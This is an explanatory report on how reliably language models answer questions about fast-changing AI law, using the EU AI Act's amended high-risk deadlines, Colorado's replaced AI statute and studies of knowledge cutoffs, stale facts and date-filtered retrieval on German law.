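# How reliable are language models on fast-changing AI law?

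## What a correct answer about AI law requires

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to questions. People use chatbots that run on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to find out what the law requires, including the law on artificial intelligence. AI law is new, and its largest piece is the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024. A few American states have passed narrower statutes. Legislators in both Europe and the United States have rewritten these laws before some of the heaviest duties in them took effect, so the correct answer to a simple question can change more than once within a year.

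Measuring a model's reliability on AI law requires knowing the right answer to each question. That answer depends on both the text of the statute and how far the rule had moved from proposal to binding duty on the relevant date.

Suppose a company that makes CV-screening software asks a chatbot when it must meet the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few practices and places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. These duties include risk management, quality standards for training data, technical documentation and a quality-management system. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, or because it is part of a product, such as a lift or a toy, that falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. CV screening falls under Annex III, which covers employment. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview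 of the law for the public, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use.

### The stages a rule passes through

An EU law starts as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each work out a position and then negotiate. When the negotiators settle on a text, the law is politically agreed but has no legal effect yet. It is adopted once both institutions formally vote for it. The EU then publishes it in the Official Journal, its gazette, and it enters into force a set number of days after publication.

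A law can be in force before all of its duties apply. Each duty has its own date of application, and people need not obey it until then. The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but the last of its high-risk duties will not apply until August 2028.

A later law may also amend a rule, changing its wording or dates, or repeal it. A court or legislature may suspend the rule, which leaves the text on the books but prevents anyone from enforcing it. American state laws go through similar stages with different names. A governor signs a bill, and its "effective date" is roughly when the duties start to apply.

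An answer can get a rule's text right but be wrong about whether the rule applies yet. A model might describe the documentation duties for high-risk systems accurately and still leave a company believing that it is already breaking the law. The Commission's wording adds to the confusion. On its official timeline, it writes that most of the Act's rules "come into force" on 2 August 2026, when it means that they start to apply. The Act itself entered into force two years earlier.

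### One question, several correct answers

In early 2026, the answer for the CV-screening company was 2 August 2026. An earlier version of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* listed that date for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products.

The Commission had already proposed the law now known as the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025. As the privacy association IAPP explained in *A view from Brussels*, the proposal would start the high-risk duties only after the Commission had confirmed that standards and guidelines were available. The duties would then apply six months after that decision for Annex III systems and twelve months after it for Annex I systems. This could have pushed the start back to December 2027. A chatbot that answered "December 2027" in February 2026 would still have been wrong to present a proposal as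 law, even though the final law also set that date, because the company would have had no legal ground for relying on the answer.

Correct answers were hardest to give in the spring and summer. According to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), talks between Parliament and Council failed in April and succeeded on 7 May. The deal replaced the conditional mechanism with fixed dates. On the same day, the Commission announced in its press release *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) that the rules for employment and several other areas "will apply from 2 December 2027", although the law had not changed yet. Parliament was more careful. It said in its own announcement, which PubAffairs Bruxelles reposted as *AI Act*, that both institutions still had to adopt the deal and intended to do so before 2 August 2026, when the existing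 high-risk rules would start.

Parliament approved the text on 16 June. The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act*, records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, and notes that the Council still had to act. The Council did so on 29 June, but ComplexDiscovery pointed out that the amendment was still awaiting publication. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final form of the AI Omnibus, is dated 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

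| When the company asks | Stage of the AI Omnibus | Correct answer for a CV-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| January to early May 2026 | Proposed | 2 August 2026; the Commission has proposed a delay |
| 7 May to 28 June 2026 | Politically agreed; Parliament adopts on 16 June | 2 August 2026; an agreed text would move this to 2 December 2027 |
| 29 June to 26 July 2026 | Adopted by both; published on 24 July | 2 August 2026 on paper; 2 December 2027 as soon as the new law enters into force |
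| Since 27 July 2026 | In force | 2 December 2027 |

In the weeks between the agreement and publication, a correct answer had to give both the deadline still in law, 2 August 2026, and the agreed new date, 2 December 2027. A company told only the first date might have spent heavily to meet a deadline that was about to be postponed, while one told only the second would have been relying on a change that was not yet law. A good answer would also have treated the delay as increasingly likely as the votes went through, since by July little remained except signature and publication.

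### The answer in December 2026

Today the answer is 2 December 2027. The amended Article 113 sets that date for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. In the Omnibus's preamble, EU legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up national authorities.

A correct answer must also say whether the duties cover systems already on the market. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that is on the market before its date of application is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly on or after that date. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on sale before then. So a company that starts selling a CV-screening tool in 2026, only to private employers, and never significantly changes its design may not have to meet the duties. If the tool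 is intended for use by public authorities, the company must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A model that answers only "2 December 2027" gives the right date but omits the exemption, which may be what matters most to this company.

It would also be wrong to tell the company that the EU has "delayed the AI Act". The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, stressed that the Omnibus suspends none of the duties that already applied. The current version of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the Official Journal agree on the following dates:

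- The first eight prohibitions, which cover practices such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work, have applied since 2 February 2025. So has the duty to promote AI literacy, meaning staff's understanding of the AI they work with.
- Duties for makers of general-purpose AI models, the kind that chatbots run on, have applied since 2 August 2025.
- Transparency duties under Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. One of them, the duty to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026.
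- A ninth prohibition, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, is new. As the Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), it took effect on 2 December 2026.

The AI literacy duty already applies to the CV-screening company, and its wording has changed although its start date has not. Article 4 used to require companies to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Since 27 July 2026 they must take measures "to support the development of" that literacy, and are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level. A question about what the company owed its staff in spring 2026 must therefore be answered from the old wording, even though the new wording applies today.

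Summaries of these rules, including official ones, contain mistakes. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the deadline for national "sandboxes", which are supervised settings where companies can test AI systems, but the Official Journal gives 2 August 2027. The Council also describes the extra time for marking AI-generated content as three months, but 2 August to 2 December is four. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* is thorough, but its opening paragraph says all the high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Further down, it correctly gives 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. It also describes the marking duty as postponed in general, although only systems already on the market got extra time. These errors are small, but a model that copies one of them will give a wrong date that appears to be backed by a respectable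 source.

### Colorado: a law replaced before it started

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, was one of the first broad US state laws on AI. It was enacted on 17 May 2024 and was originally due to take effect on 1 February 2026, according to *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* by the security company Bright Defense. Colorado later postponed the start date to 30 June 2026, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler also reports in *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

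The law did not take effect on that date. The AI company xAI challenged it in federal court on constitutional grounds, and the US Department of Justice intervened on xAI's side. On 27 April 2026, a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the law, according to the law firm McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*. Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. The state senate passed it on 7 May and the house on 9 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law covers "consequential decisions" about consumers made on or after 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

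Colorado's 2024 AI Act went from scheduled to suspended to replaced in less than three weeks. On 26 April, the correct answer to when it would start was 30 June 2026. Two days later the date was the same, but the state could not enforce the law. From 14 May, the correct answer was that the act would never start and that a different statute would replace it in 2027. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) still gave the old date on 8 June.

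The content changed along with the date. The law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* that the new statute drops the general duty of care and the annual impact assessments. Companies must still disclose their use of automated tools in such decisions and keep records, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. People loosely call both statutes "Colorado's AI law", and the second is in the same part of the state's consumer protection code as the first. A model that mixes them up could tell a company to prepare an annual assessment that Colorado law will not require.

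As of December 2026, the governor has signed the new act, but its duties do not yet apply. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the start date. The attorney general's detailed rules are less certain. The statute requires them by the same day (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026), but they were still a draft at a public hearing on 26 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that businesses had only a non-binding statement that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

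The other is the lawsuit, which Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May might delay the new act. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the case was continuing and that enforcement was suspended. This evidence is thin because the site is a minor one and the April order concerned the old statute. The best available answer is 1 January 2027, with a warning that a court could still interfere.

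### Terms for describing how models answer

Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A model with a cutoff in March 2026 was trained on text in which the AI Omnibus is a proposal and the duties for CV-screening tools apply from August 2026.

In a closed-book test, the model answers from memory, without documents or a search engine. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first fetches documents that seem relevant, and the model then writes its answer from them. RAG can give a model information from after its cutoff, provided the search finds a current page. If the search finds the Commission's old timeline, the model can report it accurately and still give the company the wrong year.

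A hallucination is an invented or false statement. In legal work, the term also covers citing a real source that does not support the claim. This error is harder to spot than an invented case because a reader who looks up the source will find that it exists.

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 90% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about ninety of them are correct. In symbols, P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p for every value of p. A model can be poorly informed and still well calibrated if it gives low confidence to the answers it is likely to get wrong.

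An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's answers against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. Researchers use them because lawyers' time is expensive. The grades are only as current as the rubric, so a judge using a rubric written before July 2026 would mark "2 December 2027" as a mistake.

### Four tests of a reliable answer

A reliable answer must apply the right rule, which for the CV-screening company is the one for systems listed in Annex III. The answer "2 August 2028" would be wrong because that date, though it is in the same law, applies to products such as lifts and toys.

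It also has to use the wording that was legally valid on the date the question concerns. That date is usually today, but a dispute over staff training in spring 2026 depends on the old Article 4, so the newest text gives the wrong answer. The dates of application are part of the text, so a model that still gives 2 August 2026 for the CV-screening tool is also using the wrong version.

A correct answer must also include the rule's status at that moment, whether proposed, agreed, adopted, in force, applicable, suspended or repealed. The chatbot that treated the May agreement as law fails this test, as does one that tells a Colorado employer in December 2026 that the new act is already binding. Where the status is unsettled, as it is with the xAI lawsuit, a reliable answer has to include that fact.

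The last requirement is a source that supports the answer. The AI Act as published in 2024 can't support the date 2 December 2027, because it gives a different date. The Council's timeline is also a bad source for the sandbox deadline, because the date it gives is wrong. Where a summary and the Official Journal differ, the Official Journal governs. This is also the easiest of the four requirements for a reader without legal training to check, by opening the cited text and looking for the date.

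## Why models learn outdated or mistaken law

A chatbot without a search engine can't look up the law. Its developer trained the model on a large amount of text by adjusting internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicted each next word well. When a user asks about the AI Act, the model uses those weights to produce a likely answer. Pages that gave 2 August 2026 as the deadline for high-risk systems, pages that gave 2 December 2027, and pages that got the law wrong all shaped the weights, which contain no record of which version of the law was valid when.

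Researchers have mostly studied the consequences using encyclopedia articles, news, medicine and finance. Two of the studies below deal with legal change, one with a reform of Vietnam's provinces and the other with Bangladeshi customs law. None of the studies tests models' recall of AI law, so much of what follows about the AI Act is inference.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers usually publish a single knowledge cutoff for each model. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) argued that one date is not enough and introduced the "effective cutoff", the date of the version of a resource, such as Wikipedia, that a model's knowledge matches best. They gave the hypothetical example of someone who takes tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, unaware that its knowledge of the tax code stops in 2022. Their tests, however, used Wikipedia and the *New York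 Times*.

For the Wikipedia test they took 5,000 heavily edited articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how well each model predicted each version, using a quantity called perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of word pieces (tokens) in the passage, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Familiar text has low perplexity. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

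Models trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from that month, as expected. RedPajama was trained on data that included a March 2023 copy, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for near-copies of the same articles and matched each copy to the monthly version it most resembled. In RedPajama's data, over 80% of the copies predated 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. A crawl made in 2023 also collects pages that haven't been updated since 2016. Another dataset, RefinedWeb, excluded wikipedia.org but still contained Wikipedia text that other sites had copied. Developers filter out duplicates, but the filters missed many copies that differed only in spacing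 or citation numbers.

Outdated descriptions of statutes probably also end up in training data. A law firm's 2024 post listing the AI Act's original dates stays online unless someone takes it down, so a crawler can still collect it in 2027. Duplicate filters are also poorly suited to this problem, because the old and new texts of an article of a law may differ only in a date.

Later work confirms that the gap exists, though its size depends on what researchers measure. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the perplexity test on five newer open models and found that the best-matching Wikipedia versions were 37 to 63 months older than the end of the training data. The paper also tested which tense models use for a given year. A model tends to continue "In 2019 there" with "was", but uses "is" or "will" when the year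 is later. Across 13 models, the year at which the tense switched was on average within ten months of the training cutoff. The two results are compatible, since training data can run to the end of 2023 while the typical copy of an article in it dates from 2019. The age of the typical copy is more worrying for legal questions, because the answer depends on the text of the rule.

Perplexity tests need access to a model's internal probabilities, which most commercial developers do not give. The alternative is to ask questions about dated events and see when the correct answers stop. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,713 questions about news events. Scores for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b dropped in September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff. Scores for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 dropped twice, in February 2023 and December 2024. They averaged 1.25 out of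 2 before the first drop, 0.93 between the two and 0.05 after the second. The second drop fits the stated cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues tentatively suggest that the first may reflect separate phases of training, but the model also declined far more questions after it, so part of the drop may be due to caution. Asking a model for its own cutoff is not a reliable substitute for these tests, as xAI's Grok-4 gave a date a year too early.

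Stated cutoffs for current models look more accurate, at least for finance. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from January 2023 to September 2026. It fitted a curve to each model's accuracy over that period, and took the month when accuracy finished falling and levelled off as the end of the model's knowledge. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, that month matched the stated cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, it came two and four months after the cutoff, respectively. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) had warned that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date.

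Even when a model's boundary is placed in the right month, its scores can start to decline long before then. Haiku 5.5's scores started falling in October 2025, eight months before its boundary. The boundary also varied by subject, from March 2026 for market movements to August 2026 for economic policy.

Negotiators agreed on the AI Omnibus, which changed the AI Act, a week after GPT-6 Astra's stated cutoff of 30 April 2026, and it entered into force in July. If the model's legal knowledge fades the way its financial knowledge does, its weights may contain some reports of the agreement but little or nothing about the entry into force. A user could not tell this from the stated date alone.

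### Do old statements win because there are more of them?

The usual explanation for why models learn outdated law is that the old rule has been online longer and appears more often, so the model learns it better. The part of this explanation that links frequency to recall is well supported. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined OLMo, a model with public training data, and found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that the model recalls it correctly. This means that going from 10 mentions to 20 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

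That result concerns facts with one right answer. It can explain why models state outdated law only if old statements of the rule outnumber new ones in the training data and models favor the more frequent version when the two conflict.

The first step is plausible for the AI Act. August 2026 was the legal deadline for nearly two years, long enough for many checklists and slide decks to repeat it, while the December 2027 deadline has been law for about four months. However, this inference is based on how long each date has been law, not on a count of pages, and many recent pages mention both dates.

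The best evidence for the second step comes from Cheng and colleagues, who tested a model trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile. The original Pile deliberately includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. Without those duplicates, the sharp low point at March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier, so the number of copies affects which version a model fits best. However, the test measured how well the model fit a text, not how well it answered questions, and removing duplicates also changed other parts of the dataset.

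Models may give outdated answers partly because older sources appear more often in their training data, but a study of medical questions does not show this. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight models on 512 questions whose answer had changed between one systematic review and the next. The models gave the outdated answer 32% to 41% of the time, but each question had only three possible answers (supported, refuted or not enough information), so blind guessing would produce the outdated one about a third of the time. Vladika and colleagues also found that older reviews appear more often in OLMo's training data, and proposed this as a cause. Yet OLMo had the lowest share of outdated answers of the eight and scored better against the newest answers than against the old ones.

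Sometimes the model has learned the new fact and gives the old one anyway. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, studied 8,746 changes of office holder, such as a new head of state or chief executive, in four small open models. They looked for cases that meet two conditions:

- P(old | question) > P(new | question)
- P(new | question with a date) ≫ P(old | question with a date)

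In 4% to 10% of the changes where a model could produce the new name, it gave the old name when asked plainly and the new one when the question included a date. Starting the question with "As of" and a date recovered the new name in 61% to 81% of those cases. Hossain and colleagues suspect the cause is greater exposure to the older fact, but they tested this only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families.

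The same pattern appears on a much larger scale in Vietnam, where the law actually changed. On 1 July 2025 the country reduced its 63 provinces to 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on which province various places belong to. Twenty models knew about the reform, meaning that they gave the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reorganisation. When the question didn't mention it, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. Adding a month and year to the question raised six models to 100%.

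Some of this comes from the wording of the questions, which used old addresses and so can prompt a model to answer with the old province. When Phan and Nguyen used post-reform place names that had also existed before the reform, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 named the new province first 85% to 93% of the time. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of them, so wording can't explain all of it.

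Newer models do somewhat better. Of 13 Claude releases, the four oldest did not know the reform. The other nine did, but only Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 named only the new province about half the time without a prompt. More post-reform text in newer training data could explain this trend, but so could better training methods. Phan and Nguyen did not examine training data, and they offer the dominance of older text only as a possible cause. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Earlier work found that models were more likely to stick with a memorised fact that contradicted the prompt when the fact was frequent in training, but the newer study found that the strength of this effect varies from model to model.

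For anyone asking about AI law, an important detail of the Vietnamese study is where the date was placed. Chatbot operators often put today's date in the system prompt, the instructions that users do not see. With the date there and step-by-step reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of answers. With reasoning on and the date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. "As of December 2026, when do the high-risk duties apply?" is therefore probably a safer question than the same one without a date, although nobody in this line of work has tried it on the AI Act.

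Models can also learn a broad change but miss its details. Several models correctly identified the new province for 68% to 84% of the wards (the smallest administrative units) in merged provinces, but identified the new ward for at most 4% of those that had been renamed. Similarly, a model could learn that the EU postponed its high-risk rules but miss the exemption for systems already on the market, which received far less coverage than the delay.

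### Mistakes in what people write about the law

Training rewards a model for predicting text as written, whether or not the text is correct. Much of the online text about the AI Act is commentary by law firms, vendors, researchers and officials, and some of it misstates the law or was already out of date when it was published.

Two academic papers from 2026 show the difference. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), written in April, correctly described the Digital Omnibus, the package that contained the AI Omnibus, as a set of proposals. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026), posted in September, gave August 2026 as the start for most of the remaining duties. The table compares both papers, and two pages whose errors were discussed earlier, with the Official Journal.

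| Page | What it says | Official Journal | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nannini and colleagues, 7 April 2026 | The Digital Omnibus consists of proposals | AI Omnibus in force since 27 July 2026 | Right when written, now outdated |
| European Commission press release, 7 May 2026 | High-risk rules for employment "will apply from 2 December 2027" | 2 August 2026 until the Omnibus entered into force; 2 December 2027 since | Premature when written, now right |
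| Tao and colleagues, September 2026 | "most remaining obligations apply from 2 August 2026" | High-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Outdated for high-risk duties when posted |
| Tao and colleagues, September 2026 | "Limited-risk systems" are a level in the Act's structure | No article creates such a class | Wrong from the start |
| Future of Privacy Forum timeline, 2026 | All high-risk rules were originally due on 2 August 2026 | The original date for Annex I products was 2 August 2027 | Wrong from the start |

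The sentence giving the August date in the September paper may well have been true when Tao and colleagues first wrote it, as they inspected their compliance tools in September 2025. It could also be read as a rough summary of the Act's general start date, except that the paper lists the high-risk duties immediately afterwards. A developer or search engine that favours recent pages would still rank this paper above the July issue of the Official Journal, which has the correct dates.

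"Limited risk" is a different sort of mistake, unrelated to any amendment. It is a popular label for systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots that must tell people they are talking to a machine. Article 50 attaches those duties to particular uses, and a high-risk system can have them too. For example, a chatbot that interviews and ranks job applicants is high-risk and must also disclose that it is an AI. A model that has learned the levels as separate categories may leave out one set of duties. The label also varies, and Tao and colleagues call the same group "transparency-risk" elsewhere in their paper.

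Five hand-picked statements can't show how common such errors are, and neither study of training data measured how often online legal commentary is wrong or how much its errors change a model's answers. Cheng and colleagues counted old copies, which were accurate in their day, and Vladika and colleagues only raised the possibility that models learn misreported findings.

### Why further training is an unreliable fix

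Training a new model after every amendment would cost far too much. A developer can instead continue training an existing model on newer text, or edit it by changing the weights that seem to produce one fact. A common worry is that the model retains the old rule after such updates. The evidence is mixed, and none of it concerns law.

There is some evidence that training a model on new facts does not fully replace the old ones. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) trained a small model on deliberately false facts, such as Paris being the capital of Germany, and found that they only partly replaced the existing ones. Even for facts the model had not known before, it gave the planted answer only 55.6% of the time. By contrast, *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) describes cases in which continued training moved a model towards the current answer, for example on who the US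 president is, but these are individual examples without a success rate.

Updates can also damage a model's knowledge of the old fact. This is a serious fault in law because the old wording still governs earlier events. A question about staff training in spring 2026, for example, needs the old Article 4. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) asked updated models for facts that had since changed, stating the period in each question. Edited models scored at most 0.303 out of 1. Models given continued training scored 0.782, and adding a modified form of preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, raised this to 0.954. The test gave continued training an advantage, because its training text included questions about the old facts. A developer updating a model on AI law would similarly need to teach it both versions of the law with their dates.

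Learning new facts can also make a model forget other facts it learned recently. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a small model twenty invented facts one after another. After the twentieth, the model correctly answered 2.9% of questions about the first nineteen when training repeated the same statements, and 36.8% when it used varied examples. The AI Omnibus made far more than twenty changes, so a model taught them one after another could forget earlier ones in the same way.

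An update may also change what a model states without changing related behaviour. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to make models treat a different year as the current one. An instruction in the prompt changed the year that models stated in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by their verb tenses in only 1.7%. Further training on text with shifted dates made the verb tenses match the intended year in one of eight models. Editing the weights could change either the stated year or the verb tenses, but not both together. Similarly, a model might give the new deadline when asked and still draw up a compliance plan around the old one, though no one has tested this with a statute.

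Developers can supply the current law along with the question instead of changing the model's weights, but the model may still rely on the rule it remembers. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) tested models on Bangladeshi customs law and found that they tended to follow a confident answer from memory over the official text they were given.

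## Experiments with questions whose answer an amendment changed

An ordinary law exam is a poor test of whether a model relies on outdated statutes, because most rules stay the same for years and a model can answer from old text and still be right. To measure this, researchers need questions whose correct answer changed on a known date. Several groups published such tests in 2026, using German, French, Chinese and Bangladeshi law, but none used AI law. The German test most resembles the case of the company with the CV-screening tool, because its questions describe a practical situation and the answer depends on an amendment that may not be in the model's training data.

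Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, looked for two opposite errors. One is staleness, applying a rule that the legislature has since amended or repealed. The other is recency bias, preferring newer law even when an older version governs the case.

### Building the German questions

In one question, a landlord gives a tenant notice on 10 February 2025. The tenant can't find another flat and emails an objection on 20 February, citing hardship. The landlord replies that the objection is invalid because it is not a letter signed by hand. The landlord would have been right until the end of 2024, because Section 574b of the German Civil Code required a written objection. Since 1 January 2025, the section has required only "text form", meaning a legible statement on a durable medium that names the sender. An email qualifies, so the objection is valid. A model that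 has learned only the old version of the section will answer that it is invalid.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model, wrote all the questions. For questions like the tenant's, the software picked a random section that had changed after 1 November 2024 and gave Gemini the text before and after the change. The sections came from six federal statutes, on subjects from criminal procedure to income tax. Gemini had to confirm that the change was substantive, such as a new deadline or amount, and then invent a case dated after it. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer checked the questions and kept 312 of 697, rejecting more than half even though Gemini had been given the relevant versions of the law. They rejected questions where the amendment had only tidied the wording, where both versions led to the same result, or where Gemini's own answer contained legal errors.

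The tenant's case is one of 115 that require a rule from after 1 November 2024. Another 113 require an older version of the law. In one of these, a police officer in March 2017 ordered a blood sample from a driver who smelled of alcohol, without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful at the time, but an amendment in August 2017 made such orders lawful. The remaining 84 also require an older version, but combine several provisions. For example, an auditor who negligently approved false accounts in March 2020 owes the company at most €1 million of its €1.2 million loss, because the legislature only raised the cap later.

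### As-of filtering, step by step

The models answered in four settings. One was closed-book. In the web setting, the ChatGPT and Claude models had their own search tools and decided for themselves whether to search, while a script ran the searches for DeepSeek and pasted in the results. The other two settings used as-of filtering, which restricts retrieval to the versions of a law that were valid on a given date. For the tenant's question it works like this:

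1. A text-matching rule finds the date in the question, in this case February 2025.
2. The model names the statute that the question concerns, the Civil Code.
3. The software discards every version of the Civil Code's sections that was not valid on that date. A version v stays only if start(v) ≤ t ≤ end(v), where t is the date from the question.
4. The system picks the relevant sections from what remains. One variant turns the question and the legal text into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and takes the six passages closest to the question. The other shows the model the statute's table of contents and lets it choose.
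5. The full text of those sections goes into the prompt, and the model writes its answer.

The old Section 574b never reaches the prompt, so the model can apply it only from memory. An ordinary search by meaning, however, may return the outdated version of an article instead of the current one. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) explains that successive versions often differ by a single rate or threshold, so their embeddings are almost identical.

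### Results on law newer than the model

Prior and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose training data ended before November 2024, on the 115 questions about recent amendments. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored each answer from 0 to 1 on its outcome, its reasoning, the provisions it cited and the version of the law it applied. The table gives the share of answers with a perfect score and the number of refusals.

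| Setting | Model | Outcome | Reasoning | Version | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 0% | 14% | 0 |
| Closed-book | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 0% | 5% | 22 |
| Web search | ChatGPT-5.1 | 47% | 3% | 17% | 0 |
| Web search | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 63% | 17% | 56% | 0 |
| As-of filtering, table of contents | ChatGPT-5.1 | 83% | 46% | 73% | 2 |
| As-of filtering, table of contents | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 50% | 71% | 2 |
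| As-of filtering, embeddings | ChatGPT-5.1 | 83% | 50% | 75% | 1 |
| As-of filtering, embeddings | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 87% | 51% | 70% | 0 |

ChatGPT-5.1 reached the correct outcome on 46 questions (40%), but none of those answers rested on fully correct reasoning. Most were probably guesses, or came from some other mistake that happened to favour the right side, rather than from partial knowledge of the new law. Many of the questions have only two possible answers, such as valid or invalid, and random guessing would get about half of those right. Applying the old law correctly would have produced the wrong outcome every time, because the reviewers kept only questions on which the old law gives a different result.

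The refusal counts matter more to a user than the difference between 40% and 24%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 questions and got 28 of the other 93 right, about 30%. ChatGPT-5.1 declined none, so a tenant who asked it about the email would have received a definite answer every time, usually the wrong one, with no sign that the law might have changed.

Web search helped Claude Sonnet 3.7 much more than ChatGPT-5.1. With it, Claude applied the right version of the law in 56% of its answers, and ChatGPT did so in only 17%. One possible reason is that each model decided whether to search, and a model that is confident in the old rule is less likely to do so.

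With as-of filtering, both models did far better, and how the system picked the sections made no significant difference. Only about half of the answers had perfect reasoning, but the average score on all four criteria was between 0.78 and 0.88, so the typical flaw was small.

### When the older law governs

Prior and colleagues switched to newer models for the questions that need an older version of the law. The facts in these questions dated from 2005 to 2024, so the difficulty was choosing the right version rather than knowing about a recent change. On the 113 questions about a single provision, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome in 35% of closed-book answers, 64% with web search and about 80% with as-of filtering. ChatGPT-5.2 did slightly worse with web search (47%) than without it (50%), and rose to 73% with filtering. DeepSeek v3.2 never got above 50%, so giving a model the correct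 text is evidently not enough if the model is weak at applying it.

To look for recency bias, the team split these questions at 30 October 2014, the midpoint of the period. Average scores were slightly higher on the later cases, but the difference was statistically significant only with web search, where it was 0.20 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale. Prior and colleagues suggest that search tools favour fresh pages and so return the current statute even when the question concerns an old one. This is plausible, and earlier work they cite found that language models rank passages higher when they have newer dates. But the same gap would appear if older versions of German statutes were harder to find online. Prior and colleagues call their evidence for recency bias mixed.

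Models may get these questions wrong partly because of how they search. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) tested legal search agents, which are models that run a series of searches on their own, and counted the queries that mentioned a date or period. Untrained agents wrote between 97 and 227 such queries over the test. After training that rewarded correct answers to dated questions, an agent built on the same model wrote more than 500, and its answers fitted the date in question much more often.

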